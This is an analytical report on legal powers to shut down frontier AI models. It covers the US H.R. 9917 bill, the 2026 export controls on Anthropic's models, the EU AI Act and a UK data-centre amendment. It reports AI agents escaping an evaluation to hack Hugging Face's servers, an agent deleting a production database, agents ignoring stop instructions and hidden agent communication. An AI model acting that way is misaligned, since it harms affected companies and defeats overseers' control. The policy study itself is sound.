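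The timetable would also require some companies to build their controls before seeing CISA's voluntary technical standards for shutting a system down. Those standards are due after 180 days, while the agency's binding rules are due after 90.

The bill would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, which is slow for a law about emergencies. New York's amended RAISE Act allows at most 72 hours, and the federal bill sets no shorter deadline when lives are in danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took one weekend. The Secretary can order a stop only after finding that an incident has happened, and the company often holds most of the evidence, so a company could lawfully wait until the crisis was over before telling anyone.

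### How an order would work

Suppose a freight railway uses an agent, built on a hosted frontier model, to schedule its trains. The agent removes a limit on its own permissions and carries on after the railway's staff tell it to shut down. Under the bill, an order would go through these steps:

1. **The Secretary finds that a covered incident has occurred.** There are four kinds: interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down; unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage; concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario". The agent's refusal to stop is enough, even if no train has been delayed.
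2. **The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.** Neither can veto the order.
3. **The Secretary orders a proportionate response.** If only the railway's agent has misbehaved, suspending the railway's account might be enough. If the same fault has appeared in other customers' agents, the Secretary could have the company stop the model.
4. **The company carries out the order as soon as practicable.** It preserves the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), warns users how the order may affect them, and confirms to the Secretary that it has finished.
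5. **CISA checks.** It can audit the company, examine telemetry or inspect the site.
6. **The Secretary reports to Congress.** The report covers the finding, the company and each action ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

Preserving the weights makes the order reversible and lets investigators study the model that failed. Outside verification is also a strength of the procedure, because a company under pressure might shut down its public service but overlook copies its own researchers were running.

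The emergency clause is weak in its first step, which requires that an incident has already occurred. A credible warning is not enough, although Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", according to Congressman Ted Lieu. The rival FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before an incident by suspending a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

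This gap affects one of the two cases that the sponsors say their bill addresses. Lieu calls June's export controls against Anthropic a blunt trade instrument and wants to replace them with a proper procedure. But officials imposed them after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That bypass was a weakness, and on the public evidence no model had pursued a goal of its own, hidden from its monitors or caused the required damage. Homeland Security therefore could not have used the new power in June, and Commerce would still have had to improvise.

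### Appealing against an order

Suppose the Secretary issues the order at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must obey the order in the meantime. If it files at the last moment, the Secretary has until the following Monday to decide, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer by then. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., until 30 April, and the bill doesn't require it to ask the Secretary first.

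Keeping the order in force during an appeal is sensible, since otherwise any company could delay a shutdown by filing a petition. Reconsideration is a weak safeguard, because the official who gave the order reviews it and can reject the petition without giving a reason by letting five days pass. A company with a good case would go straight to court and ask the judges to suspend the order. Federal appeals courts can generally do this, although the bill does not mention this power.

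The bill also sets no expiry date for an order, no test for lifting one and no duty to review it. Even if the company fixed the fault behind an order within a week, the shutdown could last until the Secretary ended it or a court intervened. If orders expired after two or three weeks unless a judge renewed them, much of the fear of political misuse would be addressed, and the power would hardly be weaker in a real emergency.

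### The July attack and the exemption for testing

The bill was apparently drafted before the attack on Hugging Face became public, though Lieu and his critics both link the two. According to Lieu's press release, the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the attack, and Reason reports concerns that it is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The sponsors evidently introduced an existing draft when the news broke, which may be why it fits the incident so badly.

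Broadband Breakfast identifies two difficulties. One of the models was unreleased, and the attack began inside a test.

The unreleased model is the smaller problem, because offering a system to third parties is a condition for the company and not part of the definition of the technology. If OpenAI falls under the bill because of its commercial products, its duties arguably extend to every model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, including a research prototype. OpenAI could argue that the three conditions refer to "such technology" and so apply to each model separately. Even under that reading, the bill might cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and which the reports don't describe as unreleased.

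Under the bill, an event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws, but it does not define "structured testing".

OpenAI would have a reasonable argument that the exemption applied. The company had planned the exercise, set the tasks and scored the results. According to Roll Call, it publicly said the attack happened during "an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Perhaps the environment was not controlled, since the agents got out of it, and in that case the exercise was not red-teaming. But it was still structured testing, and Congress would have included the word "other" to cover tests that lack one of the three features.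 The exemption is also justified because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and they would do so less often if every alarming result could bring a federal order.

The government would reply that the exemption protects what happens inside a test, and Hugging Face's production servers were outside it. Nobody had asked Hugging Face to take part. The requirement of a controlled environment shows what kind of testing the drafters had in mind. On this reading, "other structured testing" still has a purpose, because it covers contained tests that use no adversarial method. OpenAI's own account helps the government, because the company acknowledged that the models had exceeded the intended scope of the evaluation, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

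The government's reading is better, because an exemption that still applied after an agent reached a stranger's computers would reward the company for failing to contain it. But the official would have to rely on that reading within hours, against a company that could afford to fight it, and might well hesitate. The incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 also took place during tests, so the bill would not have applied to any of them on OpenAI's reading. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence that ends the exemption once a system affects computers outside the test without their owner's consent.

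Even if the government won that argument, it would face another obstacle. The attack killed nobody, and no public estimate puts the damage near $100 million, so the most likely ground for an order is a loss-of-control scenario. The bill defines this as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Lieu writes that the model "was just trying to finish its homework". If so, OpenAI intended the goal, and the agents only used a forbidden method to reach it. METR's finding that the agents' main goal was to learn how the scorer worked helps the government a little, as does their unauthorised message board, which a lawyer could call concealment. A definition based on unintended conduct would avoid this dispute.

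Even if the government won on every point, a shutdown order would have come too late, because outsiders learned whose agents were responsible only after OpenAI had begun to stop them. The reporting duty might have helped more. If the internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in late May already counted as an incident, a report would have been due by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the attack. The bill would also let CISA issue subpoenas and investigate without a company's invitation.

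### How much counts as loss of control

The definition is broad enough to cover everyday mistakes, even though it may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Unintended conduct on its own qualifies only if it kills ten people or costs $100 million, but a loss-of-control scenario qualifies without any harm. The bill's examples include a system that changes its operational rules without permission and one that disobeys an instruction in a "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define.

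Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April and then wrote that it should have asked first. The deletion was a disaster for the company but hardly a reason for a cabinet secretary to act. A shop's chatbot that granted refunds without the shop's approval would also be pursuing an unintended goal.

Failures to stop could produce far more cases. The bill counts an autonomous agent as an AI system, so interference with an instruction to shut down a single agent may qualify as an incident. If users gave a company's coding agents a hypothetical 100,000 instructions to stop each day, and the agents failed to stop 1.4% of the time, the rate from ShutdownMod's developer sessions, the company would have 1,400 possible incidents to report daily. With anything like that many reports, CISA would struggle to find the serious ones among the trivial ones.

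The vague wording also widens the Secretary's discretion. Almost any large model will do something unintended in a given month, so an official who wanted to restrict one could usually find an incident to cite. Requiring a minimum level of actual or threatened harm would limit when the official may act, in addition to the proportionality rule's limit on what the official may order.

### Published weights, in-house models and foreign developers

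The bill best fits closed-weight models that are offered as hosted services. A developer that only publishes weights for others to download may not be offering a hosted service or anything similar, and it might earn too little from the model for the bill to cover it.

A company that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model on its own servers must be able to "shut down such technology". Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not limit this requirement to copies the company controls. Taken literally, the requirement is impossible to meet once others have downloaded the weights, so the company could comply only by never publishing them. A court would probably avoid so drastic a result, and CISA could address the problem when it revises the definitions. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers might also fall under the bill if it earned $500 million from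 the model, but it could at least shut down the copies on its own machines.

The bill does not cover a laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it only in-house, because the laboratory has no third-party customers and earns no revenue from the technology. If such a model escaped human control, it could do as much damage as one on sale. Requiring customers and revenue is a convenient way to spare small firms, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

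The bill's definitions do not mention nationality, so a Chinese company with a large hosted service could meet them. But CISA may investigate abroad only as far as applicable law allows, and a fine would have little effect on a company with no staff or assets in the United States. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is right that American law does not govern Chinese systems in practice.

### Whether the fines would deter a large company

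CISA could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaching the bill's ordinary duties, such as maintaining a shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It could impose either fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing, and it would have to consider the company's good faith and its record.

A fine of $20 million a day is less than a fifth of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. The table compares the fine with the revenue such a company would lose by obeying a shutdown order.

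| Share of revenue the order cuts off | Revenue lost each day by obeying | Maximum fine each day for defying | Cheaper choice on these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5.5 million | $20 million | Obey |
| 18% | $20 million | $20 million | About equal |
| 50% | $55 million | $20 million | Defy |
| 100% | $110 million | $20 million | Defy |

Revenue overstates the loss, because a company that stops a model also saves the cost of running it. If those savings came to half the revenue, a complete shutdown would still cost $55 million a day, nearly three times the fine. Some customers might also accept an older model for a while, which would reduce the loss. The fine is therefore large enough to enforce a narrow order, but not a complete shutdown.

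The flat fine is hardest on the smallest companies covered. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in less than $1.4 million a day, so even the ordinary fine of $2 million exceeds its daily revenue. A maximum based on a percentage of revenue, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would treat companies of different sizes more evenly.

In an emergency, the courts would probably matter more than the fines. The Secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal judge for "appropriate relief", which could include an injunction. A company that ignored an injunction would be in contempt of court, and the judge could keep raising the penalties. Few executives would risk that, or the lawsuits that would follow if the model then hurt someone.

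A grace period weakens the fines further. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a routine test, but the clause applies to the entire section, including emergency orders. If a company was ordered to stop its model and the stop control failed because of a software bug, the company could argue that it had 30 days to fix the bug and would owe nothing. At $20 million a day, it would avoid $600 million in fines over the 30 days. Congress could close this loophole by excluding emergency orders from the grace period.

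### Supporters and critics

Most of the backers Lieu lists are advocacy groups that want limits on advanced AI. They include the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI. No AI developer is on the list. ControlAI's Connor Leahy called the bill a step in the right direction and said more work was needed on the danger of human extinction.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, makes a commercial argument for the bill. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says, predicting that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. There is some evidence of this demand, since some companies already ask AI suppliers for contract terms resembling a kill switch, according to Bhargava. But these terms protect only the customer who signs them, so they would not have helped Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in this test. Protecting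 companies that have no such contract is a better reason for legislation than the hope of increasing sales.

Lieu also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As he describes it, the question was about what companies must be able to do, so the poll is weak evidence that voters support the more contentious half of the bill, which would let Homeland Security order a shutdown.

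Thierer, the most prominent critic, objects to government kill switches in general and compares this bill to American drone rules. The United States required years of approvals and paperwork for drones, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. The comparison is weak, and would fit a licensing scheme much better, because H.R. 9917 requires no approval before a company trains or releases a model. Bhargava raises a more practical objection. She expects opposition because shutdown controls are costly to build and some existing systems lack them.

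The bill's name may be a problem for the administration. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the June restrictions alarmed other governments and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio then asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Their task would be harder if an act of Congress had those words in its title. On the day Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, a White House official told Reuters (2026) that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the OpenAI incident.

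### What OpenAI and Anthropic want instead

The companies have written more about how to stop AI than about this bill. Anthropic did not immediately comment on it, according to *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Mandiner. A month earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC that the company wanted to be able to take its foot off the accelerator and press the brake.

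In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, named the federal measures his company favoured. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* mentions the framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and a Senate proposal led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, but not Lieu's bill. "Whatever we can get through," Lehane said. In its federal blueprint, OpenAI accepts compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models but insists that the evaluator's role is "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

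Both companies set out their views in more detail in October, when California was preparing its own recommendations. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises their letters to Governor Newsom. OpenAI proposed that the law require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. It wants to divide the duties among developers, cloud providers and the businesses that deploy models, according to what each controls. That would help a company that sells a product built on someone else's model. It would also settle the problem of published weights, which, OpenAI notes, a developer cannot always disable on other people's machines.

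Anthropic suggested "circuit breakers" that could isolate a single agent, a customer, a deployment or a whole model. Anthropic would also let the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model temporarily if an independent evaluator had first confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. The suspension could cover in-house use and further development as well as public deployment.

Anthropic's plan is stronger than H.R. 9917 in two respects. It allows action before an incident, and it expressly covers models that a company keeps to itself. It is slower, because the evaluator and the judge are involved before the stop, whereas Lieu and Moran put the order first and the court afterwards. The federal sequence is right for an agent attacking a power grid, but there may be time to convince a judge when a dangerous weakness has not yet been exploited, such as the one officials feared in June.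 OpenAI's proposal, as reported, relies on the developer to recognise the threat, which took OpenAI a week in July.

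## Powers that governments already have to halt a model

Neither H.R. 9917 nor the companies' counter-proposals had become law by early December 2026. But the US government had already caused two frontier models to go offline worldwide that June by applying export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a power to withdraw models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

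### What the Commerce Department ordered

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). The restriction applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that it covered the company's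 own foreign employees.

Under the order, American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both off for everyone. Its other models kept running. Press reports often call the episode a government-ordered shutdown, although the order did not require Anthropic to cut off all users.

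Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved American organisations to use Mythos 5, including the foreign staff of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The public had been without it for just over 18 days. S&P Global (2026) describes the reversal as partial, but Lutnick's final letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models" without exception.

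### What the two sides say about the reason

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two incompatible accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.

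Anthropic does not say in either of its two statements whether officials asked it to act before they issued the order. The order would be easier to defend as a last resort after the company refused to co-operate than if it came without warning. On 18 June, four members of the House, including Ted Lieu, asked Lutnick whether officials had made such a request and what he would require before lifting the order, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office.

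On 12 June Anthropic said the bypass had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws. On 30 June it acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, but reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat them on the publicly available models.

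Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards may still have a flaw and the researchers may have reached their view after the order. The department could settle this by publishing its evaluation.

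### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give officials expanded early access to any future model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

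Lutnick said on 26 June that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These commitments cover much more than the fault, which one filter had largely fixed. Anthropic had supported much of this co-operation before, so the order may not be why it agreed, but with its two best models offline it was in a weak position to refuse.

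### Whether using a model is an export

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, so its legal grounds are known. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited:

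- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The first provision does not fit the order well, because it concerns particular countries and Lutnick restricted access for everyone who was not American, including Canadians. The second has its own procedure for identifying an emerging technology, which includes public notice and consultation between agencies. The four House members asked whether the department had followed this procedure. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not need one.

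Using a hosted model may not count as an export, so export controls may not cover it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control unless the user also received the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power.

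The government's best reply is that a rival could distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, so enough access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software, which an engineer can turn back into something like its source code. Even so, the rules do not count showing the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests another route, treating dangerous answers, such as working attack code, as controlled technology. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their harmless answers.

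The government's legal position is strongest for an order limited to a model's weights, because weights are the easiest part of a model to classify as technology. But such an order would also do the least to halt the model. It would hardly affect users of a hosted model, and would mainly affect the developer's foreign engineers, some of whom might be needed to repair the fault.

### Review by the courts and the risk of arbitrary use

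Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. No judge has ruled on whether the order was legal, so Commerce could send a similar letter to another company.

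Even a longer case might not have produced much scrutiny, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution, not just that it weighed the evidence badly.

Officials may have singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over its contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat and what companies should do about it.

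Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. This weakens the suspicion somewhat, since Anthropic was not the only company officials wanted to slow down. But officials had given Anthropic an order rather than a request. Whether that difference was fair depends on whether Anthropic had already refused a request, as Sacks claims.

### The executive order of 2 June

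Trump had signed the milder version of his order on early access to models ten days before Lutnick's letter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the head of the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It gave other officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners.

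Lutnick cited export law, not this order, as the legal basis for the action against Anthropic, and the scheme did not yet exist on 12 June. More notice might not have helped, since Anthropic says the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the licence demand a stark contradiction of that promise. The demand did contradict it politically, but probably not legally, because the promise covers only that section and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers.

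But the June letter gave the voluntary scheme some force. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. OpenAI waited until 8 July, when the administration reportedly approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. A developer may still legally release a model without approval, so the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes slightly too far when it concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. But few developers will risk releasing without approval after June, and they do not have the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing statute would normally provide.

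### How the European Commission can have a model withdrawn

The EU's powers cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, so it could not have used these powers in June. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

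Suppose a hosted chatbot begins to give criminals usable plans for attacking hospital networks. Under the AI Act, the Commission would normally work through these steps:

1. **Warning.** A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a concrete risk at EU level. Companies that build on the model can complain, and developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents themselves.
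2. **Documents.** Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the developer's records, giving its reasons and a deadline.
3. **Evaluation.** Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of the member states. It can demand access through an API or by other means, including to source code, and can appoint outside experts.
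4. **Talks.** The developer may offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.
5. **Measures.** Under Article 93 the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
6. **Fine.** Under Article 101 a developer that ignores the request can owe up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

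A systemic risk comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

The Commission can demand measures to reduce the risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Oddly, the Act doesn't set this condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately, so a court would probably ask why a milder measure was not enough. In the hospital example, a better filter might be enough.

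Before imposing a measure, the Commission must tell the developer the exact grounds and allow at least ten working days for a response. In an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards, but must then promptly review its decision. The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, which stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

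### What a European withdrawal would leave running

The Commission does not appear to have requested a withdrawal or recall, or fined a developer, in its first four months with these powers. This is weak evidence that it is reluctant to use them, because a full evaluation could easily take that long and the AI Office can ask for documents or hold talks without announcing it.

Under the Act, a withdrawal stops new supply, while a recall aims to get back or disable what customers already have. With a hosted model, a developer can do both by refusing requests from European customers. Downloaded open weights would stay in use. The hosted model would also still serve the rest of the world, so an agent run from Texas could hack into a hospital in Lyon. The developer could also keep using the model for its own research outside the EU.

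As under H.R. 9917, a rich developer might decide to pay the fine. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion, which it earns there in about eight weeks. If it expected a withdrawal to last much longer, defying the Commission could be cheaper on revenue alone. But it would also risk a second fine, lawsuits and damage to its standing with every other European regulator, and those risks may deter it more than the first fine.

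### Existing powers and a dedicated shutdown order

The table sets the two existing powers beside the order that H.R. 9917 would create.

| | US export-control letter | EU request under Article 93 | Order under H.R. 9917 (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk that foreign military intelligence could use the model | Withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate" | A serious incident that has already happened |
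| Speed | Hours | Probably months, or less in an urgent case | As soon as the company can act |
| Reach | Foreign nationals, anywhere | Supply within the EU | All users of a covered company's system |
| Safeguards | No hearing beforehand, and narrow court review | Reasons, a hearing and court review | Consultation, reconsideration and an appeal |
| Openness | Private letter | The Commission informs member states but has no express duty to publish | Report to Congress, with no deadline |

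An official in Washington could conclude from the first column that the country needs no kill-switch law, because one letter took two models offline in an evening, faster than any new statute is likely to work. Kessler seems sympathetic to this view. When a Republican member suggested that Congress examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

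The letter halted the models only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. A developer that checks its customers' passports could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and the model would stay available to anyone in the United States with the required documents. Export controls are designed to keep a capability away from other countries, so they are not suited to stopping a system that is out of control at home.

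In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, there was no foreign customer to cut off. A letter like Lutnick's could have made the emergency worse by keeping foreign engineers away from the models while the agents carried on. It also could not have required OpenAI to build a better alarm or a stop control in advance.

Other American powers have similar gaps. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers the sanctions law, which reaches some cloud services, but finds it an even weaker basis because it exempts "informational materials". In November the department introduced a rule on remote computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives a company with headquarters in China more than a set amount of computing power, a limit that about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips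 would exceed. The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad, so Washington could use it to deprive a Chinese developer of the machines that run its model. It does not cover American models on American servers, but it shows that the government can set export controls through a detailed public rule and invite comments, which it did not do in June.

Europe has a stronger case for needing no new law, because the AI Act already contains the power to halt a model, the tests for using that power and a right of appeal. But the Act doesn't give regulators clear authority over models that a developer has never put on the market, and they can enforce an urgent withdrawal only by imposing a fine later.

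The case for legislation is therefore stronger in the United States, but authorizing shutdown orders would not be enough. If Congress did so and left "is informed" letters as they are, an official could avoid the new safeguards by sending a letter instead. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override to apply to every such restriction, whichever law the government uses.

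## The British proposal to shut down data centres, and its rejection

British supporters of a kill switch have concentrated on data centres. In spring 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system running inside one, during an emergency. His proposal, new clause 12 (NC12), was an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules that hospitals, energy companies and other essential services have had to follow since 2018. The bill would extend those rules to large data centres, as peers heard in a July debate recorded by Westminster Brief.

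Eleven other MPs signed the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and an independent. They included George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the government did not endorse NC12, so it was a backbench proposal.

Sobel made his case in a debate on 2 June, which is extracted in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026). He told MPs that Britain was not truly sovereign while it was "helpless to act in an AI emergency", and that most people would be surprised to learn that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre. No statute specifically provides one. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency, and they might be able to use these to close a data centre,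 but the Act does not require operators to install a stop control or practise using it.

### When a minister could have ordered a shutdown

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) provided that regulations "may confer" last-resort powers on the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of a government department. The powers would not have existed until the government wrote those regulations, and it could have accepted the amendment without ever writing them. The amendment would only have required the government to publish some guidance and to report to Parliament every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies.

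If ministers had made the regulations, the Secretary of State could have ordered a shutdown only in an "AI security or operational emergency". This required reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of at least one of the computer networks the law protects.
2. An AI system that a data centre runs has caused the compromise or contributed to it.
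3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

The clause defines a catastrophic risk as one with a reasonable likelihood of causing large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Suppose criminals use an AI service in a data centre near London to break into the systems that control a city's water supply. The minister could act before the supply was disrupted, because disruption need only be reasonably likely. The minister could act even if the AI had done exactly what the criminals asked, since the clause covers harm by "autonomous or non-autonomous means". In this respect NC12 is broader than the US bill, H.R. 9917, which applies only when a system misbehaves.

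In another respect it is narrower than its supporters claimed. Sobel said the power would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and would apply where there was good evidence that things were about to go wrong. But the second condition covers only an AI system that a data centre has "used or deployed", which the clause defines as making it available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A model that a company was still training, or kept for its own researchers, would not qualify. The first condition also requires that a compromise has already begun. The minister would therefore have had no power to intervene over a very dangerous model trained in Britain until it had users and a compromise had begun, caused by one of them or by the model itself.

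The clause calls its powers "last-resort", but it does not require the minister to try a milder measure first, to end the order by a certain date or, as H.R. 9917 would, to keep it proportionate. The minister could also choose freely between stopping one AI system and closing the whole data centre, including every unrelated service in it.

### Duties on data-centre operators

The regulations would have had to make operators prepare for an order. The duties applied to data centres used for training, deploying or operating AI, and covered four areas:

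- having the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown
- keeping a secure channel through which the minister could send the order
- holding regular emergency exercises
- reporting on the incident, and taking steps to prevent another, before reopening

These duties are the strongest part of the amendment. An official who has never tested the line to a data centre may find that nobody answers at night, or that the engineer on duty cannot tell a genuine order from a hoax. H.R. 9917 leaves such preparations to rules that an agency would write later.

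Breaching any of these duties would have been an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence, was committing it or might be about to, the regulations could have allowed officials to close the premises, turn off systems or take other action to control the risk. Read literally, this would have let a minister close a data centre for skipping a drill, even with no emergency under way. But the clause did not make it a separate offence to disobey a shutdown order, so the regulations would have had to do so.

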